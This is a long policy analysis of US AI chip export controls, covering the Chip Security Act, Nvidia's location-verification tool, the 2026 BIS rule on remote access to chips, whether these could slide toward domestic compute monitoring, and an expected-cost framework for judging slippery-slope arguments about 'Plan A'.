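Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, in May 2025, seven months before Nvidia released its tool. The tool therefore cannot explain why they proposed the bill, which weakens the possible objection that the tool made tracking easier for Congress to require.

Political pressure probably explains why Nvidia made the tool compulsory. Its 30 November announcement came the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to meet three House committees investigating whether chips had reached China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Pressure explains less well why the software exists, since customers also use it to find overheating chips and wasted power.

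If the tool had also made a legal mandate more attractive, we might expect the bill to have become stricter after December 2025. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compares the original bill with the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 and complains that it became weaker. Rehman is a campaigner with no legal training who wants tougher rules. The original bill required basic location checks within 180 days of becoming law, while the newer version allows a year. Rehman suspects that the chip industry lobbied for the delay.

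The Commerce Department could choose to check the chips through inspections, statements by the companies, or signals from the chips themselves. It would have to require methods that were "feasible and appropriate" when the bill became law. Nvidia's tool could affect which methods count as feasible, because the company would find it hard to call location checks infeasible after requiring its own customers to accept them. The voluntary tool may therefore lead to a stricter version of the mandate, even though the mandate was proposed first.

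Before the tool appeared, the public argument was largely about a more drastic measure, building kill switches or secret access into chips. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against this in August 2025. He said that hackers and hostile governments would exploit such features, and that they would damage trust in American technology. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government project to encrypt telephone calls while keeping a way for officials to listen. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the government abandoned it. Reber's argument is strong against a device that lets someone else disable a chip, but much weaker against a program that only reports the chip's location.

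In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, made a broader claim, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. He added that they had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

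Foster has an interest in showing that his bill would work, but Nvidia's announcement later that month supports part of his account by showing that tracking is practical when the data centre cooperates. It is less certain whether tracking works against a smuggler who removes the software or fakes its signals. The bill deals with this partly by requiring companies to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be.

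The bill also includes a process for extending its requirements. The Commerce Department would have to study stronger safeguards within two years of the bill becoming law, and would then have up to two more years to require any it considered appropriate. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks would be due by December 2027, the study by December 2028, and any stronger safeguards by about December 2030. Under the original version, the department had to impose the safeguards it found appropriate, but under the March version it "may" do so. Critics who fear kill switches can check whether the final text rules them out.

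The March version lets the department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants these records to be compulsory, partly because they could help verify a future AI treaty. They would make an agreement like Plan A cheaper to enforce, so this would be a cost-lowering slope that some supporters openly want.

### What Congress has done

In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose him. The provision had bipartisan support, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, but Congress dropped it.

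A year later congressional leaders approved three chip bills for the next defence bill. The Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland describes the other two alongside the Chip Security Act:

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also limit Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.
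- The MATCH Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. The government would first negotiate with allied countries and then apply the limits to foreign companies.

These bills are better explained as a reaction to the loosening of chip limits than as a further step in tightening them. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in early 2026 to approve an earlier version of the AI Overwatch Act, members of both parties objected to the H200 sales that President Trump had just allowed. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, opposed the bill. An earlier limit may have helped the bills by making sales to China seem abnormal, but the immediate cause was that the administration had relaxed it.

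Nvidia was less successful in keeping the bills out of the defence package than it had been in 2025.

Even so, the chip industry won some concessions. The committee's version of the AI Overwatch Act would have blocked Blackwell sales for at least two years. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML from servicing certain machines in China, but the current version would let them do so with American permission. This is as expected if a few large companies can resist wider controls better than scattered users can.

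The three bills are not yet law. When Eastland reported on them on 4 December 2026, leaders had not published the final defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the chances of passage are good, but until it votes, the three bills show only what lawmakers want and can't be counted as another rule that widened.

### Widening abroad

Limits on chips for China have already spread to other countries, as predicted, and the original limits caused much of the spread. Chinese companies had little reason to use intermediaries in Singapore or Malaysia when they could buy directly from Nvidia. The limits gave them one, and BIS then extended its licence requirements to the countries where the intermediaries operated. Without limits on China, there would be little case for requiring licences for Malaysia.

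BIS will very likely add more countries where investigators find smuggling, because it now has a procedure for doing so and needs no vote. Worldwide licensing is much less likely, because the government has abandoned one such scheme and withdrawn another, and large chip companies and friendly governments share an interest in opposing a third. The prediction that limits on chipmaking tools will keep growing is also well supported, though rivalry with China would probably have led to many of them anyway.

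Supporters of the limits can accept all this and still think the widening worthwhile, because a limit on China achieves little if anyone can avoid it through Malaysia. The burden falls mainly on foreign buyers. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), chips for US-headquartered companies are exempt from the five-country licences if the companies meet reporting requirements. A Malaysian cloud company could therefore need a licence when an American competitor in the same city did not.

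Good evidence also supports the fear that governments will use chip limits to decide who may compute. A system that BIS justified on national security grounds has become a way to collect 25% of a sale. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government made licences for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates conditional on matching investment in American AI infrastructure. BIS can disqualify a laboratory that tests H200s "at any time and for any reason", and Congress has exempted BIS's export decisions from most ordinary court review. Critics can object to these uses of existing powers without predicting a wider rule.

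### Reach into American data centres and homes

The record abroad is weak evidence about controls on chips inside the United States, because the export statute covers sales to other countries and transfers within them. The Chip Security Act would cover only chips that leave the country, and Nvidia's new requirement does not apply to American cloud companies. Exporters of H200s must tell BIS the total number they have shipped to American commercial customers, but not the customers' addresses. A duty to register or track chips in American data centres would need another legal basis and much more information.

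Equipment already in place could make that step easier. If Nvidia met the location requirement by building a device into every chip, because separate export versions cost too much, American data centres would soon be full of those devices. Congress could then order operators to use them without making anyone replace a chip. Software or inspections of foreign sites would leave much less in American data centres for Congress to use, so the choice of method matters more to Americans than the export requirement itself.

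Foster has announced that he intends to go further and introduce a bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before each chip could connect. If the bill covered chips in the United States, a sponsor of the narrower bill would be proposing domestic licensing. His plan shows that this is a real possibility, but one congressman's intention is weak evidence that Congress would agree. The risk that chip controls will help bring about registration or licensing in American data centres is modest, though it would rise if makers built the location checks into all their chips.

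The link to licences for personal hardware is weaker still. Brian Mast, the Republican who sponsored the AI Overwatch Act in the House, said he should have "absolutely no business" deciding whether Nvidia could sell chips for playing games on an Xbox. In 2023 BIS extended an existing exception for consumer devices to some less powerful chips. Export limits don't give officials a list of the people who own graphics cards or the power to stop an American from buying one.

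The export limits of October 2023 nevertheless covered the RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, and Nvidia replaced it in China with a slightly slower version. More gaming cards will cross a fixed performance limit as they get faster. Americans can still buy them freely, but if Congress or BIS required location checks on exported gaming cards, Nvidia might also build the checks into the cards it sells in the United States. Critics who worry about personal hardware should therefore watch which chips the Chip Security Act would cover and whether BIS raises its performance limits as ordinary graphics cards improve.

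## Applying the checks to cloud oversight

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy the most advanced American AI chips could usually rent them in another country. A new BIS rule now requires licences for many of these rentals. The rule is good evidence that limits on selling chips can lead to limits on renting them out, but much weaker evidence that the US government will go on to identify and monitor people who use cloud services in the United States.

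### When renting was not an export

American export rules cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country. In January 2009 BIS advised that renting out computing power did not count as an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

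The advice became important for AI once Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand then rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where new data centres rented chips to Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS restricted shipments to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not expressly mention rented computing power.

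The government was also considering a rule for cloud companies inside the United States. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make these companies verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly because of hackers who rented American servers. Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. Cloud companies would have had to find out which customers were foreign, which in practice meant asking Americans too.

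The department had not adopted the proposal when President Trump revoked Order 14110 a year later. This removed the instruction to require the AI reports but did not cancel the separate 2021 order on identity checks.

Congress considered a different approach in the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology over the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

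### How the November 2026 rule works

The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppose an American supplier wants to ship H100s to a data centre in Spain, which will rent some of them to a Chinese company. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from Macau or any of the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

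National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s exceed this figure. At $40,000 each, they would cost about $30 million. Running for a year at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is close to the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a tenth of the usual American threshold for reporting. It takes only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips to exceed the same figure, so the rule will apply to smaller and smaller groups of chips unless BIS raises the figure.

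A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting 400 H100s at each of two sites that operate as one, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Such centers share work or copy data between them, and the link can be purely digital. The company could perhaps rent 400 chips at each of two unconnected sites, but it would then struggle to use them all for one training run.

A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is covered. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers from other countries who train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. If a German company rented 800 H100s in Spain to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, the supplier would need a licence.

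"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it lacks this knowledge, the supplier has to obtain the results of the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including any direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier can overcome this presumption only by resolving the doubt before it ships the chips.

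The duty can also apply to chips that are already installed. Suppose the Spanish data centre has only Spanish customers when the chips arrive but signs a large Chinese customer two years later. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within Spain, so the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run.

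BIS also announced that its 2023 restrictions already cover some rentals. It reads them as applying when a company from a listed country buys the chips or uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The two tests cover different arrangements, as these examples with H100s show.

| Chips in the data centre | Chips rented to a Chinese company | Share of the data centre | Aggregate TPP rented | Test that applies |
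|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 80% | 6.3 million | 2023 only |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 19 million | Both |
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 12% | 19 million | 2026 only |
| 10,000 | 700 | 7% | 11.1 million | Neither |

National Law Review objects that BIS is in effect banning some rentals retroactively, since companies had good reason to think they were legal. BIS encourages companies that may have broken the 2023 rule to report themselves. Critics have a fair complaint, because BIS widened the older rule by reinterpreting it, without changing the words companies had relied on.

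The rule exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop. BIS reasons that these systems pose less of a threat. A system that also generates text, images or software does not qualify. Katten points out that the introduction to the rule seems to contradict the exemption, because it gives operators who serve recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence.

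If the data centre were in Malaysia or another of the five newly licensed countries, the supplier would need a licence whoever the customers were. When the recipient is an exempt American company, the exporter must instead report to BIS every month. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the contents of each report, including the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

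### Why officials extended the limits to rentals

According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS describes the rule as a logical extension of the limits on selling chips. This fits the enforcement-need slope, and supporters also presented the rule as a response to evasion. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the end of "loopholes China has been exploiting for years".

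The earlier limits almost certainly caused this extension, as they did the five-country licences. Many of the renters were following the law as BIS had explained it, much as Nvidia did when it designed slower chips for China, but they still defeated the purpose of the limits.

But officials left the gap largely open for three years after the October 2023 rule, and in January 2026 they made it easier to sell H200s to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described this as "mixed signals", since Congress was considering limits on renting chips just as the administration allowed more sales. A critic who in 2023 predicted limits on rentals would have been right about the direction but could easily have been wrong about the timing.

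Existing rules also made the new one easier to write. BIS already had a measure of computing power, a legal category for advanced chips and a list of embargoed countries. The conditions for H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, required buyers to check their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. BIS extended that idea to data centres around the world.

It is less clear that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was seeking power for itself. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

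ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the dispute. A week before the rule appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid harming relations with China. The Commerce and Justice departments replied that Commerce had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024.

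Blame for a publicised evasion explains these events better than Niskanen's picture of an agency pursuing a larger budget, which fits them poorly. But the rule is 132 pages long, so officials must have started writing it before that week. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, so it was not simply reluctant. It will now process the licences and receive the reports, so its staff could acquire an interest in the rule even if they did not ask for it. Future budget requests would show whether that had happened.

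### Whether BIS had the legal power

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate exports, reexports and transfers of "items", as BIS explains in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A company that rents out computing power does not send its customer an item. WilmerHale therefore questions whether the act supports the whole rule. It also notes that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because the agency thought it needed a new law. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as requiring licences "based on services provided through the use of items".

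The government can reply that its new licences still apply to hardware. The 2018 act allows it to restrict a shipment because of how the recipient will use the goods, and a supplier that ships chips to Spain is exporting them no matter who rents them afterwards. This is a strong defence of the rule on new shipments.

It is a weaker defence of the rule on installed chips. When the Spanish operator signs a Chinese customer, the chips stay in the same building under the same owner, yet BIS calls the change a transfer. WilmerHale also says that BIS does not identify which prohibition existing data centres would break if they kept serving such customers without a licence.

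A court could uphold the whole rule, or it could strike down the part on installed chips and leave the part on new shipments. Companies would find it hard to get the second ruling, because Congress has exempted BIS's export decisions from most ordinary court review. They would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. If they won, BIS would need a vote in Congress before it could regulate rentals as such.

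Congress could also settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if the outgoing Congress does not pass it, but members could reintroduce it. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that the bill would probably hold back American innovation as well as foreign adversaries. That is an objection to the wider rule itself and does not depend on the rule leading to further regulation. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22, so Congress looks more likely to confirm BIS's power than to take it away.

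Critics still have reason to object to the order of events. BIS extended its rules to services while a bill that would have authorised this was pending in the Senate. It also issued an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the department relied on the 2018 act to do so. BIS is accepting comments until mid-January 2027 and could change the rule in response.

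### What later rules could do with the records

The rule will leave behind a large collection of customer records, most of them held by data centres and chip suppliers, which must be able to show them to BIS. Records held this way are harder for officials to search than a central register. But BIS does not need a court order or the data centre's goodwill to see them, because a supplier that cannot produce the records may be unable to ship more chips.

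A company that is exempt from the licence requirement may still have to give the government new information. A supplier that relies on the exemption for recommender systems has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and how the supplier checked. BIS will also learn from the monthly reports how many advanced chips American companies send to their own sites in the five newly licensed countries.

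Private contracts may make later rules easier to enforce. Katten advises data centres to ban resale to companies from the listed countries and to reserve the right to audit, suspend or drop a customer. It also advises lenders to add export checks before they finance a data centre. If BIS later requires data centres to refuse other customers, many will already have the contracts and staff to do it.

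These records would suit a wider rule on foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could lower the 12,000,000 figure, or add a country to the list of five, and the same companies would use the same forms. It can also write to an individual company and require a licence for particular items and destinations. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. Since the rule already names these further steps, critics can reasonably predict that BIS will take some of them.

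Political control over foreign computing is also a serious risk, because BIS decides applications under the new rule case by case. This lets it consider the facts of each application, but it also lets the government trade permission for something unrelated. American officials have already tied chip licences for two Gulf states to investment in the United States. A Malaysian company that needs a licence for every shipment of advanced chips would find it hard to refuse a similar demand.

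### What it would take to monitor domestic users

So far, the government has extended its limits from goods to a service, and the extension targets companies from listed countries. Critics of compute rules fear a much broader system in which officials know which Americans use cloud computing and what they do with it. Several parts of the present rule would have to change before that could happen.

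| Present rule | Change needed to monitor domestic users |
|---|---|
| Covers data centres outside the United States | Cover data centres in the United States |
| Looks for customers with ties to listed countries | Identify American customers as well |
| Applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, about 758 H100s | Apply to amounts that one person might rent, such as a single H100 |
| Leaves most customer records with companies | Make companies send the records to the government routinely |
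| Asks who customers are, how much they use and for what purpose | Give officials access to what customers type or compute |

The most likely change is an extension to American data centres. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover them, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 1,000 H100s in Spain might try to rent them in Virginia. If journalists found several companies doing so, officials would face the same pressure that led them to restrict rentals abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could give BIS the power to respond, since American export rules already treat advanced chips inside the country as controlled items.

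Requiring US cloud companies to identify their Chinese customers could lead to checks on Americans even if nobody wanted to monitor them, because a company cannot tell which customers are Chinese without asking all of them who they are. If the requirement applied only to customers renting at least several hundred H100s, as Heim and colleagues recommend, it would mainly affect companies. The 2024 proposal had no such minimum for its identity checks, so reviving it would also affect hobbyists and students who rent a single chip.

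Some form of identity check at American cloud companies is therefore a plausible next step. The remote-access rule makes it somewhat more likely by sending Chinese demand elsewhere and by giving data centres experience with the checks. But the 2021 order on foreign customers came before the chip limits and was mainly a response to hacking. A future president could revive the 2024 proposal after a cyberattack even if BIS had never regulated rentals abroad, so its return alone would not show that the remote-access rule caused it.

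Monitoring what people compute would be a much larger change. Customer records, like developers' reports, do not contain the questions people ask a chatbot. Even if officials got those questions elsewhere, courts would probably protect the contents of private messages more strongly than customers' names or the dialed phone numbers in the Supreme Court's 1979 ruling.

The rule could lead to such monitoring in one way. A data centre has to find out whether a German customer is training a model for a Chinese company, and Katten advises asking customers to state what they will use the chips for. Some may lie. If BIS decided that written statements were not enough, it might require data centres to examine what large customers were running. That would be a serious intrusion on those companies, and the enforcement-need slope gives some reason to expect it. It would still be far from reading ordinary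 users' conversations, which would reveal little about who was renting a large cluster.

Congress could block much of this route when it next considers the Remote Access Security Act. It could limit identity checks to customers who rent hundreds of advanced chips, bar agencies from using the records for anything except export enforcement, and require officials to get a warrant before examining what an American customer is computing. If the bill's sponsors rejected such limits, critics would have better grounds for predicting domestic monitoring than they have under the present rule.

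## Deciding whether the risk justifies rejecting the rule

Even if a critic is right that a compute rule makes a wider one more likely, opposing the first rule can be a mistake, because it may do more good than the added risk does harm. The decision depends on how much the first rule raises the probability of the wider one, how harmful the wider one would be, and what the first rule is worth by itself.

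### The expected-cost rule

Someone who fears B should reject A on slippery-slope grounds only if

[P(B given A) − P(B without A)] × harm of B > net value of A.

P is the probability within a stated period, and A's net value is its benefits minus its direct costs, excluding any effects of B. If that value is negative, A is a bad rule even without a slippery-slope argument against it.

Suppose A is worth 10 units and B would do 200 units of harm. These numbers and the probabilities below are illustrations, not estimates for any real rule.

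| P(B given A) | P(B without A) | Expected cost of the slope | A's value after that cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8% × 200 = 16 | −6 | Reject A |
| 10% | 7% | 3% × 200 = 6 | 4 | Adopt A |
| 10% | 12% | −2% × 200 = −4 | 14 | Adopt A |

The rows differ only in the probability of B without A, so that probability decides the result. A should be rejected if it raises the probability of B by more than 5 percentage points, which is A's benefit of 10 divided by B's harm of 200. A critic who says only that a reporting law would leave a 10% chance of a surveillance state has not given enough information to choose a row. If B is 12% likely without A, then A lowers the risk, and the slope argument favours A. This could happen if a country with no early rule would impose a harsher one after a disaster.

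Whether to reject A can also depend on how much A itself is worth. In Reason's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, a later blog version of his article, Volokh notes that gun registration seems to have quite modest effects on crime. Even a small chance that registration would help bring about confiscation could therefore justify a gun owner's opposition. If A in the table were worth 1 unit instead of 10, an added risk of just over half a percentage point would be enough to justify rejecting it.

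A range is often enough, even though nobody can estimate these probabilities to the nearest point. If a critic thinks A adds between 1 and 4 percentage points, A passes at both ends of the range. If the range is 3 to 8 points, the critic needs better evidence, especially about what would happen without A.

### Wider rules that are hard to undo

The total harm from B depends on how long B lasts. Suppose B does 20 units of harm a year and future years count as much as present ones. If B has a 10% chance of repeal each year, it will last about 10 years on average and do 200 units of harm, as in the table. If the chance is 2%, it will last about 50 years on average and do 1,000 units. Making B 3 percentage points more likely would then add 30 units of expected harm instead of 6, which is enough to justify rejecting A.

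If B would be permanent, people who learn that A was unwise also couldn't fully correct the mistake, because repealing A wouldn't undo B. This is a reason to wait before adopting A if waiting would do little harm and other countries' experience would soon settle the doubt.

Critics still have to explain why B would last. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the first day of his second term, while the $10,000 threshold for cash reports has survived for more than fifty years. The fear that B would be permanent is most reasonable when B would help those in power stay there, for example by letting them read their opponents' conversations with AI systems.

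Irreversible harm can also count in favour of the rule. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems gain control through competition, there will be "no undoing or fixing it". If the rule makes that outcome less likely, it is more valuable because the loss would be permanent. But neither side should treat the outcome it fears as infinitely bad, because even a tiny change in the probability of that outcome would then outweigh everything else, and the other side could argue the same way.

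### Whether light rules forestall harsh ones

Mowshowitz argues that governments without good tools will "grasp around for whatever is on hand" in a crisis and do worse. Volokh accepts that blocking a modest rule can sometimes lead to a severe one. How likely this is depends partly on the chance of a disaster.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI disaster within ten years. Without A, B follows a disaster 60% of the time and never happens otherwise, so its probability is 12%. With A, officials have milder options, and B follows a disaster only 30% of the time. But A also creates a 5% chance of B in a decade without a disaster, because it makes B cheaper or changes people's attitudes. The probability of B with A is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 10%.

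If the chance of a disaster were only 5%, the chance of the harsh rule being adopted would be 3% without the light rule and about 6% with it. On these assumptions, the light rule makes the harsh one less likely only if the chance of a disaster is above about 14%. People who expect disasters therefore have more reason to think a light rule will protect them from a harsh one.

Some experimental evidence comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested how voters, activists and government officials respond when companies voluntarily restrain themselves. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. An earlier version of the paper (2017) reported the effect only when nearly all companies joined.

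A reporting law would meet that condition because it binds every developer above its threshold. But unlike a voluntary programme, it would also give officials records and legal powers, so the result may not apply to the law.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found an effect in the other direction. In two studies of practices such as selling cage-free eggs, a company's announcement of a change could increase public support for a law requiring it, perhaps because the announcement leads people to see a problem that needs regulation. The effects varied with people's political orientation.

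The two findings may be compatible, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what companies had already begun to do, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about stricter rules. A voluntary step might make people more willing to accept a law requiring it but less interested in anything stricter.

Companies sometimes act as if they believe voluntary restraint can forestall regulation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, grew. In their theory, companies can use voluntary restraints to discourage consumers from campaigning for a law, because campaigns are costly. For example, consumers have a reason to spend $6 million campaigning for a law worth $10 million to them. If companies first do half of what the law would require,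 passing it would gain consumers only another $5 million, which is less than the campaign would cost.

The early regulation of genetic engineering is a mixed case. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The next year the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended a temporary halt to some of this research at Harvard and MIT. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the council's new standards were only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines. This suggests that a moderate rule can give worried politicians a model to copy.

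Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) describes a restrictive bill that New York's legislature passed despite the guidelines. The governor vetoed it after biologists lobbied furiously against it. For a time, Congress also seemed likely to create a national commission for biology like those for atomic energy, but the bill died in a House committee, partly because the committee's chair and a subcommittee's chair disliked each other.

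The NIH guidelines did not bind industry laboratories, and Time reported that the expected federal law would cover them. This gap in the light rule was one argument for a wider one. The Congressional Research Service (1982) later reported that many people had come to see the early estimates of risk as exaggerated, and that officials had repeatedly revised the guidelines to reflect this. The guidelines may have allowed time for that change of mind, but a light rule might not have lasted after a serious accident.

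The evidence from AI is just as uncertain. California's disclosure law did not stop Illinois from requiring audits. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the US government banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for fear that hackers and terrorists would use it, then lifted the ban after Anthropic promised more safeguards. The ban fits Mowshowitz's claim, because the rules for such models were still unsettled and officials improvised. But an established federal rule might have made the ban easier to impose.

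Defenders of a modest rule shouldn't count on it to prevent a severe one, and critics can't assume that a severe rule will stay unlikely if they defeat the modest one.

### Alexander's defence of Plan A

The July 2026 dispute over Plan A, the proposal for the United States and China to track AI chips and slow AI development together, involves every input to the rule. Alexander's defence starts with the harm, separating a regulation's direct effects from the effects of enforcing it. A cocaine ban, for instance, directly stops people from getting cocaine, but enforcing it has also led to no-knock raids, street searches and drug cartels. People who call Plan A a surveillance state presumably fear the effects of enforcement, and he asks why paperwork for chip factories and large data-centre companies should produce them.

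Alexander compares the plan to the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, accept inspections and prove they are secure against theft, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can see. He concedes that this system is extremely annoying for doctors and patients and causes occasional shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax costs only $14, and most people who don't make the drug hardly notice the rules.

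By his estimate, Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory burden among US industries to about the 95th. The estimate is rough. A footnote gives his own figures as the 40th and 75th, a chip expert's as the 20th and 95th, and Claude Fable's as the 60th and 97th. These figures measure the burden on companies, which is a direct effect of Plan A, and not how likely the plan is to lead to something worse.

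American drug law covers both Xanax and cocaine, which weakens the comparison with medicines. Licensed drug factories have little reason to evade the rules, but the large illegal trade led to raids and searches. Whether regulating chips would be more like regulating Xanax or cocaine depends on how many people would try to evade the rules. Alexander expects chip factories to be easy to regulate because they are few and belong to big companies. That is less reassuring if the rules later extend to consumer devices.

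He also argues that much of what critics fear already exists or will come even without Plan A. He cites, among other examples, the conditions the Trump administration placed on chip sales in January 2026. Those conditions apply to certain exports to China, so they are weak evidence of what American data centres would face without the plan.

Alexander's example of chatbot conversations is more relevant. OpenAI banned a user over violent posts months before that person killed eight people in Canada, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police. Companies can already read some conversations and report them, whereas Plan A calls for them to keep no record of what consumers type. If Alexander is right that most of the plan's downsides are coming anyway, B is likely even without A, and the slope adds little risk.

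### What the critics reply

Some readers of Alexander's essay said they feared restrictions inside their laptops more than losing the laptops. Plan A suggests that manufacturers might one day redesign consumer chips so that the chips could not train AI. Alexander sees this as a way to avoid taxes and licences, but one reader saw the redesign itself as the harm. He wrote that he did not want his hardware to control what he could do with it, and that he already chose products to avoid such limits. He could accept rules for machines too powerful to run at home, but only if the limit rose as home computers improved.

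Others doubted that regulators could separate AI chips from ordinary ones, because graphics and AI both rely on linear algebra and any general-purpose computer can do the arithmetic. One reader predicted that if the law drew a line anyway, chipmakers would design a product just below it, developers would train on that product, and officials would extend the definition until it covered almost every computer. Nvidia's slower chips for China, which led BIS to tighten its limits in 2023, show that the first part of this prediction is realistic.

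Defenders answered that AI chips differ physically from ordinary processors. They have large areas for multiplying matrices and a lot of fast memory nearby, so training on ordinary hardware is far slower. The law also sets arbitrary limits without much trouble, such as the number of rodent hairs allowed in apple butter. A critic replied that nobody profits from selling apple butter with as many hairs as the law permits, whereas a chipmaker could profit from a chip just under the limit. That incentive would put pressure on the limit, but officials would not necessarily respond by regulating every computer. They could also set the limit well above consumer products.

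The third reply is that governments would adopt only the parts of the plan that concentrate power. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could ban new open-weight models without making companies publish their research, although the plan relies on that publication to spread AI among many companies. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, 1a3orn makes a similar point about privacy, writing that the plan would cap fully private consumer use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide. It would allow 100 million with a weaker, "probabilistic" guarantee and 100 billion with none. Even if governments kept their promise, only about one chip in a million would have the full privacy guarantee.

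A commenter made the objection more general, arguing that for any plan that avoids concentrating power, there is another that is identical except that the people carrying it out keep the power, and they will prefer that one. Another participant answered that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that several governments watching one another would be much less dangerous than a single dictator. One of the plan's authors also said the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with far more private use. If so, the plan could drop its most dangerous parts without losing much of its value.

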